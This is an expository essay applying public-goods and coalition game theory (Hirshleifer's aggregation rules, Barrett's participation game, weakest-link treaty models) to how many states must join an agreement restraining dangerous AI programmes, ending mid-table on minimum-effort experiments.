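# Summation, weakest-link, best-shot and threshold public goods, and which kind frontier AI restraint is

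## Public goods, free riding and the ways contributions combine

A public good is something that many people can enjoy at once and that is hard to withhold from those who did not contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. The amount everyone gets may be the sum of all contributions, as economists had traditionally assumed, or it may be set by the smallest contribution or the largest. The economist Scott Barrett later used this idea to explain why some international agreements need every state to take part while others need only a few. To say how many states would have to join an agreement to hold back the most dangerous AI systems, we need to know, or at least guess, how their efforts combine.

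### What makes a good public

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep people from using it. A street light has both properties. If Bob pays for one outside his house, his neighbour Sally can walk home by it too, and Bob sees no worse. A grain of rice has neither property, and many goods have only one. Fish in the sea are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A film at the cinema is more or less non-rival until the seats run out, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

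These boundaries change with technology and law. Analogue radio was a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital broadcasting made it practical to exclude people who hadn't paid. Which of the finer types described below a public good belongs to also depends on what people can do at the time, so a new technique may move it from one type to another.

*Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), following Barrett's book of the same title, defines a global public good as one whose benefits are available to people in all countries if they are available in any. A slower rise in world temperatures is an example, because a country that burns less coal cannot limit the benefits of a milder climate to its own citizens.

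Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. For example, a shipowner free rides by steering by a lighthouse and paying nothing towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which every member of a group may have an incentive to free ride: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from that contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others decide. All three conditions hold for one shipowner among hundreds in a busy port.

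Within a country, the standard remedy for free riding is a tax. It is imperfect because the government has to guess how much people value the good, and people have reason to understate that value. No international authority can tax states to protect the climate or eradicate a disease, so states have to agree to contribute, and any of them can decline.

### The prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game

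Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, describes the incentive precisely. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that anyone can listen to. It costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Their combined value of 200 exceeds the cost, so they can both benefit by splitting it, with each paying 75 and gaining 25. If only one of them pays, that person loses 50 while the other listens for free. In each cell of the table, Bob's gain comes first and Sally's second.

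| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bob contributes | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| Bob does not | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If Sally contributes, Bob gets 25 by contributing and 100 by keeping his money. If she doesn't, he loses 50 by contributing and nothing by keeping his money. He does better by keeping his money in either case, and so does she, so the only equilibrium is for neither to contribute, which leaves them with no station and a payoff of zero each. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

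Not every public good produces this game. Suppose instead that neither Bob nor Sally can raise more than 75, and that money paid towards a station that never opens is lost. A lone contributor now loses 75, and the other person gets nothing to listen to. If Sally pays, Bob does best by paying too, because the station can't open without his share. The station is worth as much to each of them as before, but neither is tempted to free ride.

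The result is a coordination game with several equilibria, in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others do. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Brooks reproduces a tidier two-player version from a 1998 textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Contributing costs a player 1, and each player receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise.

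| | Column player contributes | Column player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row player contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Row player does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both contributing is an equilibrium here, and so is neither contributing. What a player should do depends on confidence in the other. If the row player thinks the column player will contribute with probability *p*, contributing brings 2*p* − 1 on average and holding back brings 0, so contributing pays whenever *p* is above one half. (At exactly one half the players are indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium in which each contributes half the time.)

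The Hirshleifers thought it sensible for both players to contribute, since each does better in that equilibrium than in any other. But Cornes and Hartley (2007) note in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that experiments have not supported the idea that players reliably settle on the equilibrium that is best for all.

In a prisoners' dilemma, a promise to cooperate does little by itself because each party gains by breaking it, so an agreement has to change the payoffs through some reward or penalty. A credible promise may be enough in a coordination game.

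### The island of Anarchia

Hirshleifer used a story about Anarchia, a low-lying island that the sea threatens to flood, to explain how a public good can lead to coordination. Each inhabitant can build a dike along his own stretch of coast, but once the water tops the lowest dike, it covers the whole island. Everyone therefore gets the protection of the lowest dike, and anyone who builds higher than that wastes the extra effort.

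Suppose three owners would choose dikes of 2, 3 and 4 metres if each could count on the others to match. Cornes and Hartley's analysis implies that any common height from zero to 2 metres is an equilibrium. At 1 metre, an owner who builds less floods himself along with his neighbours, and one who builds more gains nothing. All three would prefer 2 metres, but no owner can raise the common height alone. The dikes won't go above 2 metres without some further inducement, because the most reluctant owner stops there. This is true even if the extra safety would be worth more to the other two than it would cost all three.

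A dike owner can't free ride on his neighbours, because if he leaves his own dike low, he gets only the protection that low dike provides. Hirshleifer concluded that communities undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods. He used this point to explain why people so often behave unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty and shirking no longer brings any advantage. Other explanations are possible, but this one is consistent with how contributions to a weakest-link good combine.

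Hirshleifer's contrasting case is missile defence, where several batteries around a city fire at one incoming missile. A single hit saves everybody and a second adds nothing, so only the best shot counts. More generally, he had in mind situations where any member's effort might secure one prize of overwhelming importance to the community. Each member can then hope that somebody else will do the job, and he found that the shortfall in provision tends to be worse than with ordinary public goods.

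Brooks thinks Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link good it made famous, because an owner who wants more protection can build a dike round his entire plot, including the inland side. In his example, two owners each hold half of a square island. Each owner's coastline is as long as two sides of the square, and the perimeter of his plot is as long as three, so protecting himself without his neighbour's help costs half as much again for a dike of any given height. If the neighbour then builds along his own coast and relies on the existing inland wall, the two of them will have built five lengths of dike, where a joint one round the coast would take four. Cooperation would therefore save them one length, but an owner can keep his land dry without it.

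The objection weakens the story more than the concept. Brooks grants that once a common dike runs round the coast, its lowest stretch determines everyone's safety. But the objection does reveal a condition that the simple version leaves out: the smallest contribution determines the outcome only where the parties have no tolerable way of protecting themselves separately. Whether they have one is a factual question to be settled case by case.

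### Four rules

A public good's aggregation technology is the rule that combines individual contributions into the total amount of the good. Hirshleifer called this the social composition function. In the table, *g*₁, *g*₂, ..., *g*ₙ are the contributions of *n* people or states, and *G* is the amount that everyone enjoys. The last column applies each rule to four contributors who give 2, 3, 5 and 6 units.

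| Type of good | Rule | Amount from 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ | 16 |
| Weakest-link | *G* = min(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ) | 2 |
| Best-shot | *G* = max(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ) | 6 |
| Threshold | *G* = 1 if *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ ≥ *T*, otherwise 0 | 0 if *T* is 17 |

A threshold good is provided only if contributions reach a certain level, *T*. Bob and Sally's radio station is a threshold good, with *T* equal to its cost of 150.

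The rules determine what one more unit achieves and who would find it worth giving. Under summation, an extra unit does the same good whoever supplies it. Under the weakest-link rule, it helps only if it comes from the contributor who gave 2, and the one who gave 6 could have given 4 less without reducing the good. With a best-shot good, the contributor who gave 6 supplies everything. The other contributions add nothing, and one more unit from any of those contributors would add nothing either. The threshold good in the table is one unit short, so any of the four contributors could secure all of it by giving 1 more, but a unit beyond that would have no effect.

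Cornes and Hartley place two kinds of goods between these extremes. In weaker-link goods, small contributions count for more at the margin than large ones but don't determine the total on their own, while in better-shot goods, large contributions count for more. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the 1983 article, models the weaker-link range by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting the smallest contribution's weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the minimum.

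### Barrett's five kinds, and AI restraint

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) carries the idea over to states. It sorts global public goods by what countries have to do to supply them:

- Single best efforts need one country, or one group of countries acting together, to succeed. Asteroid defence is the stock example, and Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives the reason: one successful interception protects everyone.
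- Weakest links need every country. The world is rid of polio only when no country has it.
- Aggregate efforts depend on the total of what countries do. Slowing climate change is one, and Anomaly points out that it could go ahead without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to make a difference.
- Mutual restraint needs countries to refrain from something, such as reproductive cloning.
- Coordination needs countries to do the same thing as one another. The Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which summarises a talk by Barrett, has the example of international time.

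Single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts are other names for Hirshleifer's best-shot, weakest-link and summation goods. Mutual restraint and coordination are a different sort of category, because they describe what countries must do or not do without specifying how the results combine or how many countries are needed. When countries refrain from burning coal, the result is a summation good, since each country's reduction adds to the total. When they refrain from keeping samples of a virus that no longer circulates, the result is closer to a weakest-link good, since one leak may be enough to start an epidemic.

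People can also disagree about what counts as a good. Barrett treats bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, and Anomaly objects that it is unclear how many people around the world have an informed opinion on these techniques, let alone want them banned. An outcome may be desirable under some moral theory even if people don't collectively desire it, but the theory of public goods is most useful when they do. A government that sees no danger in a technology doesn't want to restrain it, so its inaction isn't a free-rider problem.

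AI restraint means that states, or the firms under their law, hold back from developing or deploying AI systems that they judge too dangerous. If restraint lowers the risk of a catastrophe, it is a global public good, because it protects people everywhere, including those in countries that did not hold back. How many states have to join depends on how their contributions combine, which is called the aggregation technology. If each dangerous programme adds its own share of risk, an agreement among half the states that run one still reduces the risk. If a single programme could do all the damage, every state that could build the forbidden systems, itself or through firms in its territory, has to join. With a threshold, enough states would have to join to keep the total below the danger level. If the best protection turned out to be a defence that one country could build for all, a broad agreement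 might be unnecessary. This leaves aside whatever a state might gain over its rivals by going ahead while they hold back.

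## Summation goods and why their stable coalitions are small

When restraint is a summation good, an agreement can be useful without including every state. But states outside the agreement can free ride on it, so it is not obvious how many would join.

Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, separates joining a treaty from complying with it. Custom requires states to keep the treaties they sign, and they have a very good record of doing so, but no custom requires them to sign. Economists who study free riding on treaties have therefore concentrated on the decision to join.

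### The participation game

Economists usually model an international environmental agreement as a two-stage game. First, every state decides whether to join. Then the members jointly choose the policy that maximizes their combined payoff, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself. When deciding whether to join, every state can predict what will happen in the second stage. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, sets out the usual simplifications: there is only one agreement, any state may join it, all states decide at the same time, and members do what they have promised.

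A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). The definition comes from work on cartels, where a firm outside the cartel can sell at the high price that members maintain by producing less.

Whether a member would gain by leaving depends on the remaining members, who would choose their policy again in the interest of the smaller group. The leaver would lose little if the others kept contributing as before, but might lose a lot if they stopped.

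### Ten states and a dangerous programme

Suppose that ten identical states can each run a dangerous AI programme. Running one brings a state a gain of 1. Every programme that runs, at home or abroad, costs each of the ten states 0.3 in expected damage. (Whether the risks from real AI programmes add up like this is a separate matter.)

A state that thinks only of itself gains 1 from its programme and loses 0.3 from it, so it runs the programme whatever the others do. When all ten do this, each gets 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2. If none of them ran a programme, each would get 0, so this is a prisoners' dilemma with ten players.

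If *k* of the states form a coalition, each member's programme brings the coalition a benefit of 1 and harms every member by 0.3, a total harm of 0.3*k*. With three members the harm is 0.9, so they do best to keep their programmes running, and their agreement changes nothing. With four members the harm is 1.2, so they shut their programmes down.

| Members | What members do | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
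|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | run | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | restrain | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | restrain | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | restrain | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | restrain | 0 | (none) |

A member thinking of leaving should compare its own payoff with an outsider's payoff when the coalition has one member fewer. In a coalition of four, a member stays because, if it left, the other three would restart their programmes and its payoff would fall from −1.8 to −2. In a coalition of five, a member leaves because the other four would still restrain and its payoff would rise from −1.5 to −0.8. Members also gain by leaving any larger coalition, including the one with all ten states, where a single defector's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.7.

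No outsider wants to become the fifth member either, since joining would take it from −0.8 to −1.5. The stable coalition therefore has four members. (Coalitions of one, two or three achieve nothing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, rules them out by assuming that a state joins if it loses nothing by doing so.)

The four members are only slightly better off than with no agreement, and the six outsiders do better than the members by the 1 that they gain from their own programmes. The total loss across all ten states falls from 20 to 12, whereas universal restraint would have removed it.

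### Greater damage, smaller coalition

If each programme harms every state by *d*, a coalition of *k* members restrains once *kd* is at least 1. The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number at least equal to 1/*d*. In the example, *d* is 0.3 and 1/*d* is about 3.3, so the stable size is four. (Where 1/*d* is a whole number, members are indifferent, and the rule assumes that they restrain.) The stable size doesn't depend on the total number of states, so it would still be four if there were a hundred states instead of ten.

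Under this rule, greater damage per programme makes the stable coalition smaller. The last two columns below give the ten states' total gain compared with no agreement.

| Damage per programme to each state | Stable size | Gain from the stable coalition | Gain from universal restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

A member stays only if it expects the others to give up restraint when it leaves. When the damage is slight, restraint is worthwhile only if nearly all the states take part, so one departure would end it. Even a small group finds restraint worthwhile when the damage is severe, so a member of a large coalition leaves, knowing that the others would carry on without it. The smaller coalition that remains still does some good. In this table, as the damage rises, that good grows in absolute terms but shrinks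 as a share of what is possible.

The ten-state example is a special case of Barrett's model, which allows for any cost and any benefit. In one of his cases, each of 150 countries pays 149 to cooperate and receives 1 for every country that cooperates, itself included. All 150 can sustain the agreement, and each ends up better off by 1. He concludes that a treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gains are small.

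This pattern ends once *d* is greater than 1, because a state's own programme then does it more harm than good, and it would hold back without any treaty. Barrett thinks rich countries were in roughly this position over the ozone layer, because a ban on the chemicals that destroy it was worth so much, relative to its cost, that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. The free-rider problem in the example arises only because each government expects its own programme, taken alone, to be worth the risk.

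### The standard result of three

A state in the example either runs its programme or doesn't. In much of the literature, states instead choose how much to contribute. The benefits rise in proportion to the total contribution, and each state's cost rises with the square of its own contribution. Harstad (2024) gives a short derivation of the stable coalition size in *On International Cooperation*, and it is simpler still in units that make the constants equal to 1.

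Let *x* be the amount that a state contributes beyond what it would out of self-interest. Contributing *x* costs the state *x*²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to every other state. In a coalition of *m* members, each member's unit is therefore worth *m* − 1 to the others. The last unit costs *x*, so the members agree on *x* = *m* − 1. Each member then receives *m* − 1 units from each of the *m* − 1 others, worth (*m* − 1)² in total, at a cost of (*m* − 1)²/2, which leaves a net gain of (*m* − 1)²/2.

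If one member leaves, the remaining *m* − 1 each cut their contributions to *m* − 2. The state that left now receives (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) and pays nothing. It prefers to stay only if

(*m* − 1)²/2 ≥ (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2).

Dividing both sides by *m* − 1 gives (*m* − 1)/2 ≥ *m* − 2, and hence *m* ≤ 3.

| Members | Gain to a member that stays | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
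| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a coalition of three, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a coalition of two is also stable. In a world of ten states, the coalition of three produces a total gain of 48 across all ten, compared with 405 under full cooperation.

Harstad shows that the size of the stable coalition stays at three when the costs or benefits change. A larger benefit makes membership more valuable, but it also leads members to ask more of one another, and the two effects cancel. So the inverse relation between damage and coalition size in the ten-state example does not hold in general. It depends on how costs and benefits vary with the amount of restraint, and Harstad notes that other assumptions about them can produce large coalitions.

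### What the early papers concluded

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models, one in which states choose whether to join an agreement and one in which they play a repeated game. In both, agreements can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource.

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco had been a little more hopeful in a 1993 paper, reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks* by the Italian research institute FEEM. They agreed that stable coalitions usually have few members, however many countries negotiate. But they stressed that such coalitions do exist, which means that the decision to join resembles the game of chicken rather than a prisoners' dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Similarly, each of the ten states would prefer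 to be one of the six outsiders, but if exactly three others have joined and nobody else will, it does better to become the fourth.

Members could offer to pay other states to join. In the ten-state example, a fifth state's restraint is worth 0.3 to each of the four members, or 1.2 in all, and joining lowers that state's own payoff by 0.7. If the four members split the expense of paying it 1 to join, every state would be better off. But each original member's payoff would then be −1.75, and it could get −0.8 by leaving while the others continued their restraint. Carraro and Siniscalco prove that payments members finance from their own gains can never enlarge a stable coalition unless some states can commit themselves to staying.

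Payments can enlarge a coalition considerably if its existing members commit to staying in. In a model with quadratic costs, the two economists found that three committed countries could bring in four more. The ten-state example is more favourable, since four committed states could pay each of the other six the 0.7 it needs, a total of 4.2, and receive 7.2 in reduced damage. However, sovereign states find it hard to make such commitments.

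### Larger treaties and longer games

Real treaties usually have far more than three members. According to Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average international environmental agreement has 25 members, and more than three quarters have more than five. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, takes this view of agreements among a great many countries, and cites the four-party North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a small one that worked. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, compares the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for only 37 countries, with the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined and which lets each choose its own target. In his model, the looser procedure draws in more members because it requires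 less of each, and the total contribution can be larger as a result. Large treaties therefore don't refute the theory, though a shallow agreement can still be useful.

The main reply to the small-coalition result is that states deal with each other for decades, while the participation game lasts only one round. Harstad describes several ways in which time can help. If the game repeats, members can threaten to abandon restraint for good as soon as anyone cheats. In the quadratic model, this threat can sustain a coalition of any size if states value next period's payoff at least half as much as this period's. Treaty length can also help, through its effect on investment. Under a short climate treaty, countries invest too little in green technology, because those with more of it will have to accept deeper cuts at the next negotiation. If a member leaves, the others may sign only a short treaty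 while they wait for it to return. Their investment then falls, which hurts the absent member too, so members have a reason to stay. When investment costs are moderate, the stable coalition can be quite large. States may also look further ahead than the basic game allows. In the quadratic model, a member of a coalition of five might realise that if it left, the remaining four would soon become three. It would then get 6 by leaving and 8 by staying, so a coalition of five is stable after all, and by similar reasoning so is a coalition of eight.

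Barrett objects to the first of these mechanisms because states can always renegotiate. Suppose that all ten states are restraining and one defects. To punish it, the other nine would have to restart their programmes, which would leave each of them with −2. If they overlooked the defection, they would lose only 0.3 each. They would be tempted to do so, and a state that expects this has little to fear from defecting. Barrett therefore requires that the punishers not all prefer to resume cooperation. Under that condition, the payoffs in the ten-state example allow full cooperation among at most four states, the same number as before. Other payoffs allow larger groups to cooperate. FAO gives cases in which 67 or even 102 countries could sustain full cooperation, but for a given number of countries the gains in the second case are less than half those in the first.

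The investment argument is harder to apply to AI because it relies on a technology that makes restraint cheaper and that states neglect when treaties are short-term. Green energy fits that description, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in an agreement to hold back dangerous AI systems.

Limiting states to a single agreement can also reduce how many of them restrain. If the six outsiders in the ten-state example could sign their own treaty, four of them would gain by doing so, since each would give up 1 and avoid 1.2 in damage. Eight states would then be restraining, in two groups of four. Harstad cites Asheim and colleagues (2006), who found in their own model that two agreements can leave every country better off than one global treaty.

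## Weakest-link goods and the case for full participation

A state that quits an agreement to supply a summation good still enjoys most of the benefit. A state gains nothing by free riding on a weakest-link good, because its own shortfall lowers what it receives, but an agreement that omits even one state may be worthless.

### Matching the lowest contribution

Suppose a state that contributes *q* incurs a cost *C*(*q*) and receives a benefit *B*(*Q*), where *Q* is the smallest contribution any state makes. Its preferred level is the *q* that maximizes *B*(*q*) − *C*(*q*), which it would choose if every other state were sure to match it. As with the dikes on Anarchia, each state does best to match the lowest contribution among the others, up to its own preferred level.

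Identical states share one preferred level, and every common level from zero up to it is an equilibrium. The highest of these is also best for the group, because all states contribute the same amount and a level that is best for one is therefore best for all. Caparrós and Finus (2020) point out in *The Corona-Pandemic* that identical states that never made mistakes would need no treaty and would only have to settle on the best equilibrium.

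### Ten states when one programme is enough

Suppose now that a single dangerous AI programme is enough to do all the damage. A state still gains 1 by running one, but each of the ten states loses 3 if any programme runs, however many do. Each state ends up with 1 − 3 = −2 if all ten run programmes, as under summation, and with 0 if none do.

| What the other nine states do | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from running |
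|---|---|---|
| All nine restrain | 0 | −2 |
| At least one runs | −3 | −2 |

Universal restraint is an equilibrium because a lone defector's payoff would fall from 0 to −2, whereas under summation it rose from 0 to 0.7. Universal running is also an equilibrium. If any other state runs a programme, the damage occurs regardless, so a state that restrains only gives up its gain of 1 and ends with −3 rather than −2.

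A coalition of nine achieves nothing if the tenth state runs its programme. Each member would get −3 by restraining and −2 by restarting its own programme, so all nine do better to restart. Under summation, a coalition of four was enough to prevent 8 of the ten states' total loss of 20.

A tenth state identical to the other nine would not want to run its programme if it were confident that they would hold back. The danger comes from a state that doubts the others' restraint, can't control its own firms, or gains more from its programme than the others would from theirs.

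### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two competing criteria for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player does better in it than in any other, and universal restraint meets that test. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either.

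A state that runs a programme gets −2 whatever the others do. If *q* is the probability that all the other states restrain, a state that restrains gets −3(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than −2 when *q* is above one third. With two states, an even chance that the other restrains is enough, so restraint is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. With ten states, if each of the other nine is independently as likely to run as to restrain, the chance that all nine restrain is 1 in 512. Running is then far safer, so risk dominance favours running while payoff dominance still favours restraint.

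The table shows how likely each of the others must be to restrain before restraint is worthwhile, if their choices are independent and the loss stays at 3.

| Number of states | Required probability for each other state |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

Greater damage lowers these figures. If one programme caused each state a loss of 30 instead of 3, *q* would only have to exceed one thirtieth, and in a group of ten each other state would need to be about 69% likely to restrain. Greater damage made the stable coalition smaller under summation, but here it makes restraint easier to justify, because a state that runs its programme gives up its only chance of avoiding a much larger loss.

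Payoff dominance is intuitively appealing, but groups in the laboratory often drift towards the lowest level, and several theoretical results suggest why. Cornes and Hartley start from weaker-link goods, which lie between the summation and weakest-link types. Under standard assumptions about preferences, such a good has only one equilibrium. As the rule for combining contributions approaches the weakest-link rule, that equilibrium approaches a level below the best one. When ten identical contributors give equal amounts, an extra unit from one of them raises the level of the good by about a tenth of a unit, but that contributor gives up the whole unit.

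In one of their examples, each person divides an income between private spending and the public good, and the payoff can be taken as private spending multiplied by the amount of the good. With an income of 12, each person would like everyone to contribute 6. As the good gets closer to a pure weakest-link good, the equilibrium contribution approaches 4 with two contributors, 2 with five and about 1.1 with ten. So if restraint is almost but not exactly a weakest-link good, confidence in the others may not be enough to secure the best outcome.

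Mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose every government in the ten-state example sincerely tries to restrain, but each has a 5% chance of failing to stop a firm in its jurisdiction. The chance that the other nine all succeed is 63%, which is high enough to make trying worthwhile. Once the failure rate passes about 11%, a government does better to run its own programme.

Caparrós and Finus extend this with a model in which players sometimes choose badly, make errors that lose them little more often than errors that lose them a lot, and allow for one another's errors. They apply it to a game with eight players and seven possible levels, where the lowest level brings a guaranteed payoff and every higher one carries some risk. Even players who respond only weakly to differences in payoff choose the lowest level with a probability above 99%. A treaty can reverse this result if it forms only when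 every signatory confirms and then binds all members to the lowest level any of them proposes. A treaty of all eight removes the danger of contributing more than the rest, and sufficiently rational players join it and choose the highest level. The possibility of mistakes may therefore give identical states a strong need for a treaty they could otherwise do without.

States may also not know each other's costs of restraint. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study contributors who each know only their own cost. In the best equilibrium, everyone except those with the highest possible cost contributes less than they would like, because the extra effort would be wasted if someone else's cost turned out to be higher.

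The shortfall can be large. Suppose the amount *G* is worth *G* − *G*²/2 to each contributor. Costs per unit lie between 0 and 1, and low costs are more likely than high ones (the probability of a cost below *c* is the square root of *c*). Their formulas imply that, with two contributors, one with a cost of 0.25 wants a level of 0.75 but contributes only 0.5. The average amount of the good is one third, compared with one half if both costs were known. With three contributors, even the best equilibrium provides nothing, while full knowledge of costs would allow an average of 0.4.

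Contributors can solve this problem by talking. If everyone reports their cost and then contributes the level that suits the person with the highest cost, nobody gains by lying. Overstating a cost can only pull the common level below what the contributor wants, and understating it can only push the level too high. But in Barbieri and Malueg's model, contributors stop reporting honestly if they can signal only whether their situation is favourable, not their actual cost. Governments that keep their intelligence secret may be limited to messages of that kind.

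### Paying for the weakest member

Real states want different levels of the good, and the most reluctant state sets the limit, as the most reluctant dike owner did on Anarchia. An agreement that raises the level must include that state, which already had the level it preferred, so it loses by taking part and leaves. In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) prove that without payments between states, no coalition that improves on the no-agreement outcome is stable.

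With payments, there is always at least one stable coalition. The most reluctant state and a more ambitious partner can form a coalition that neither wants to leave, provided every outsider is less reluctant than the first state. Their joint gain is positive, and if either leaves, both return to where they started. Larger coalitions can also be stable, including one with every state.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a common level of *Q* is worth *b*(10*Q* − *Q*²/2) − *Q*²/2 to a state, where *b* measures how much it values the good. Four states have *b* equal to 4, 5, 5 and 10. Without an agreement the level is 8, the level preferred by the state with *b* equal to 4. An agreement among all four would raise it to 8.57. The payoffs below leave out payments between states.

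| State | Preferred level | Payoff with no agreement | Payoff if all four agree | Payoff if this state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (*b* = 4) | 8.00 | 160.00 | 159.18 | 160.00 |
| B and C (*b* = 5) | 8.33 | 208.00 | 208.16 | 208.33 |
| D (*b* = 10) | 9.09 | 448.00 | 453.06 | 450.52 |

State A would gain 0.82 by leaving the four-state agreement, and B and C would gain 0.17 each. D would lose 2.54 by leaving, so it can pay the other three the total of 1.16 they need to stay and still be better off. An agreement among A, B and C alone would fail because A would gain 0.14 by leaving, more than the combined 0.08 that B and C would lose by leaving and could pay to keep A in. Under summation, small agreements are usually easier to hold together than large ones, but here the larger one survives because it includes D, the state with the most to lose.

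Caparrós and Finus find that agreements are most stable when several states want similar, modest amounts of the good and one wants much more. Agreements are more stable with one rich and ambitious state than with several, because any one of several might leave, expecting the rest to keep paying. They are less stable when one state is far more reluctant than the others.

The reluctant state is also the reason an agreement is valuable. The lower the level it would choose, the more the other states gain by raising that level, but the more compensation the reluctant state needs. The four-state agreement is stable but raises the states' combined payoff from 1,024 to only about 1,029. Caparrós and Finus find the same tension in general, and compare it with Barrett's result that large summation agreements hold only when the gains are small.

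Payments can also bring back free riding. Suppose nine of the ten states are as before, but the tenth gains 8 from its programme instead of 1. The tenth then gets 8 − 3 = 5 by running it, so it won't restrain unless the others pay it at least 5. Universal restraint would raise each of the nine from −2 to 0, a total gain of 18. If they share the payment equally, each gives up 0.56. But any one of them could refuse to pay and still enjoy the result, because the other eight would still gain by paying the tenth themselves. Each payer has a reason to stay only when three are left, because two states gain at most 4 between them and can't cover the 5. In the stable outcome, three states pay 1.67 each and the other six restrain without paying.

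All ten states still hold back, a much better result than under summation. But the three payers are barely better off than with no agreement, and each state would rather be one of the six. The tenth state might also hold out for far more than 5, as the last country with a disease could once all the others had eliminated it. Since the payment depends on what the tenth state says it would give up, it has a reason to exaggerate. Contributors in Barbieri and Malueg's model have no such reason because nobody pays them.

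Sometimes the weakest state is willing but unable to do more. Other states can then build its capacity, as they did when they sent masks and ventilators abroad and treated foreign patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Caparrós and Finus observe that such help largely turns a weakest-link good into a summation good, because donors can make up what the weakest state lacks. That makes it easier to provide more of the good, but each potential donor may again prefer to leave the helping to others.

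### When contributing is not the sensible choice

The argument so far assumes that a state has no protection except the common level. Brooks objects that an owner on Hirshleifer's island can wall off his own plot, and finds the same weakness in other stock examples. Wartime Atlantic convoys, supposedly limited to the speed of their slowest ship, left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing alone, relying on its speed to escape submarines. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

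Brooks also shows that separate protection can be better for the group. If one owner on the island cares very little about flooding, the other may do best by building a dike around only his own land. In one of Brooks's cases, the two owners' combined gain is then larger than with a shared dike, even though one of them has built nothing. The textbook advice that each player should contribute holds only if the others are likely to contribute and the player would do worse by protecting only himself.

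Both conditions can fail in the ten-state example. Suppose a state can buy a defence for 1.5 that protects it completely, even from its own programme. Running the programme behind that defence then guarantees it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Universal restraint, worth 0, is still an equilibrium, but a state now needs to be at least 83% sure that all nine others will restrain, or about 98% sure of each one, up from 89%. If the defence cost less than 1, every state would do better to buy it and run its programme, and there would be no case for restraint.

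## Laboratory evidence on minimum-effort games, group size and gradual growth

Theory gives conflicting predictions about whether players of a weakest-link game will reach the best equilibrium or settle for a safer one, so economists have had people play such games for money. Most of the players are students, and how far the results apply to governments is a separate question.

### The minimum-effort game

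Most of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) brought into the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole-number effort level from 1 to 7. Each unit of effort costs the player 10 cents, and each unit of the lowest effort in the group earns every player 20 cents. The payoffs below are in dollars and include a fixed 60 cents for each player.

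| Player's effort | Group's lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
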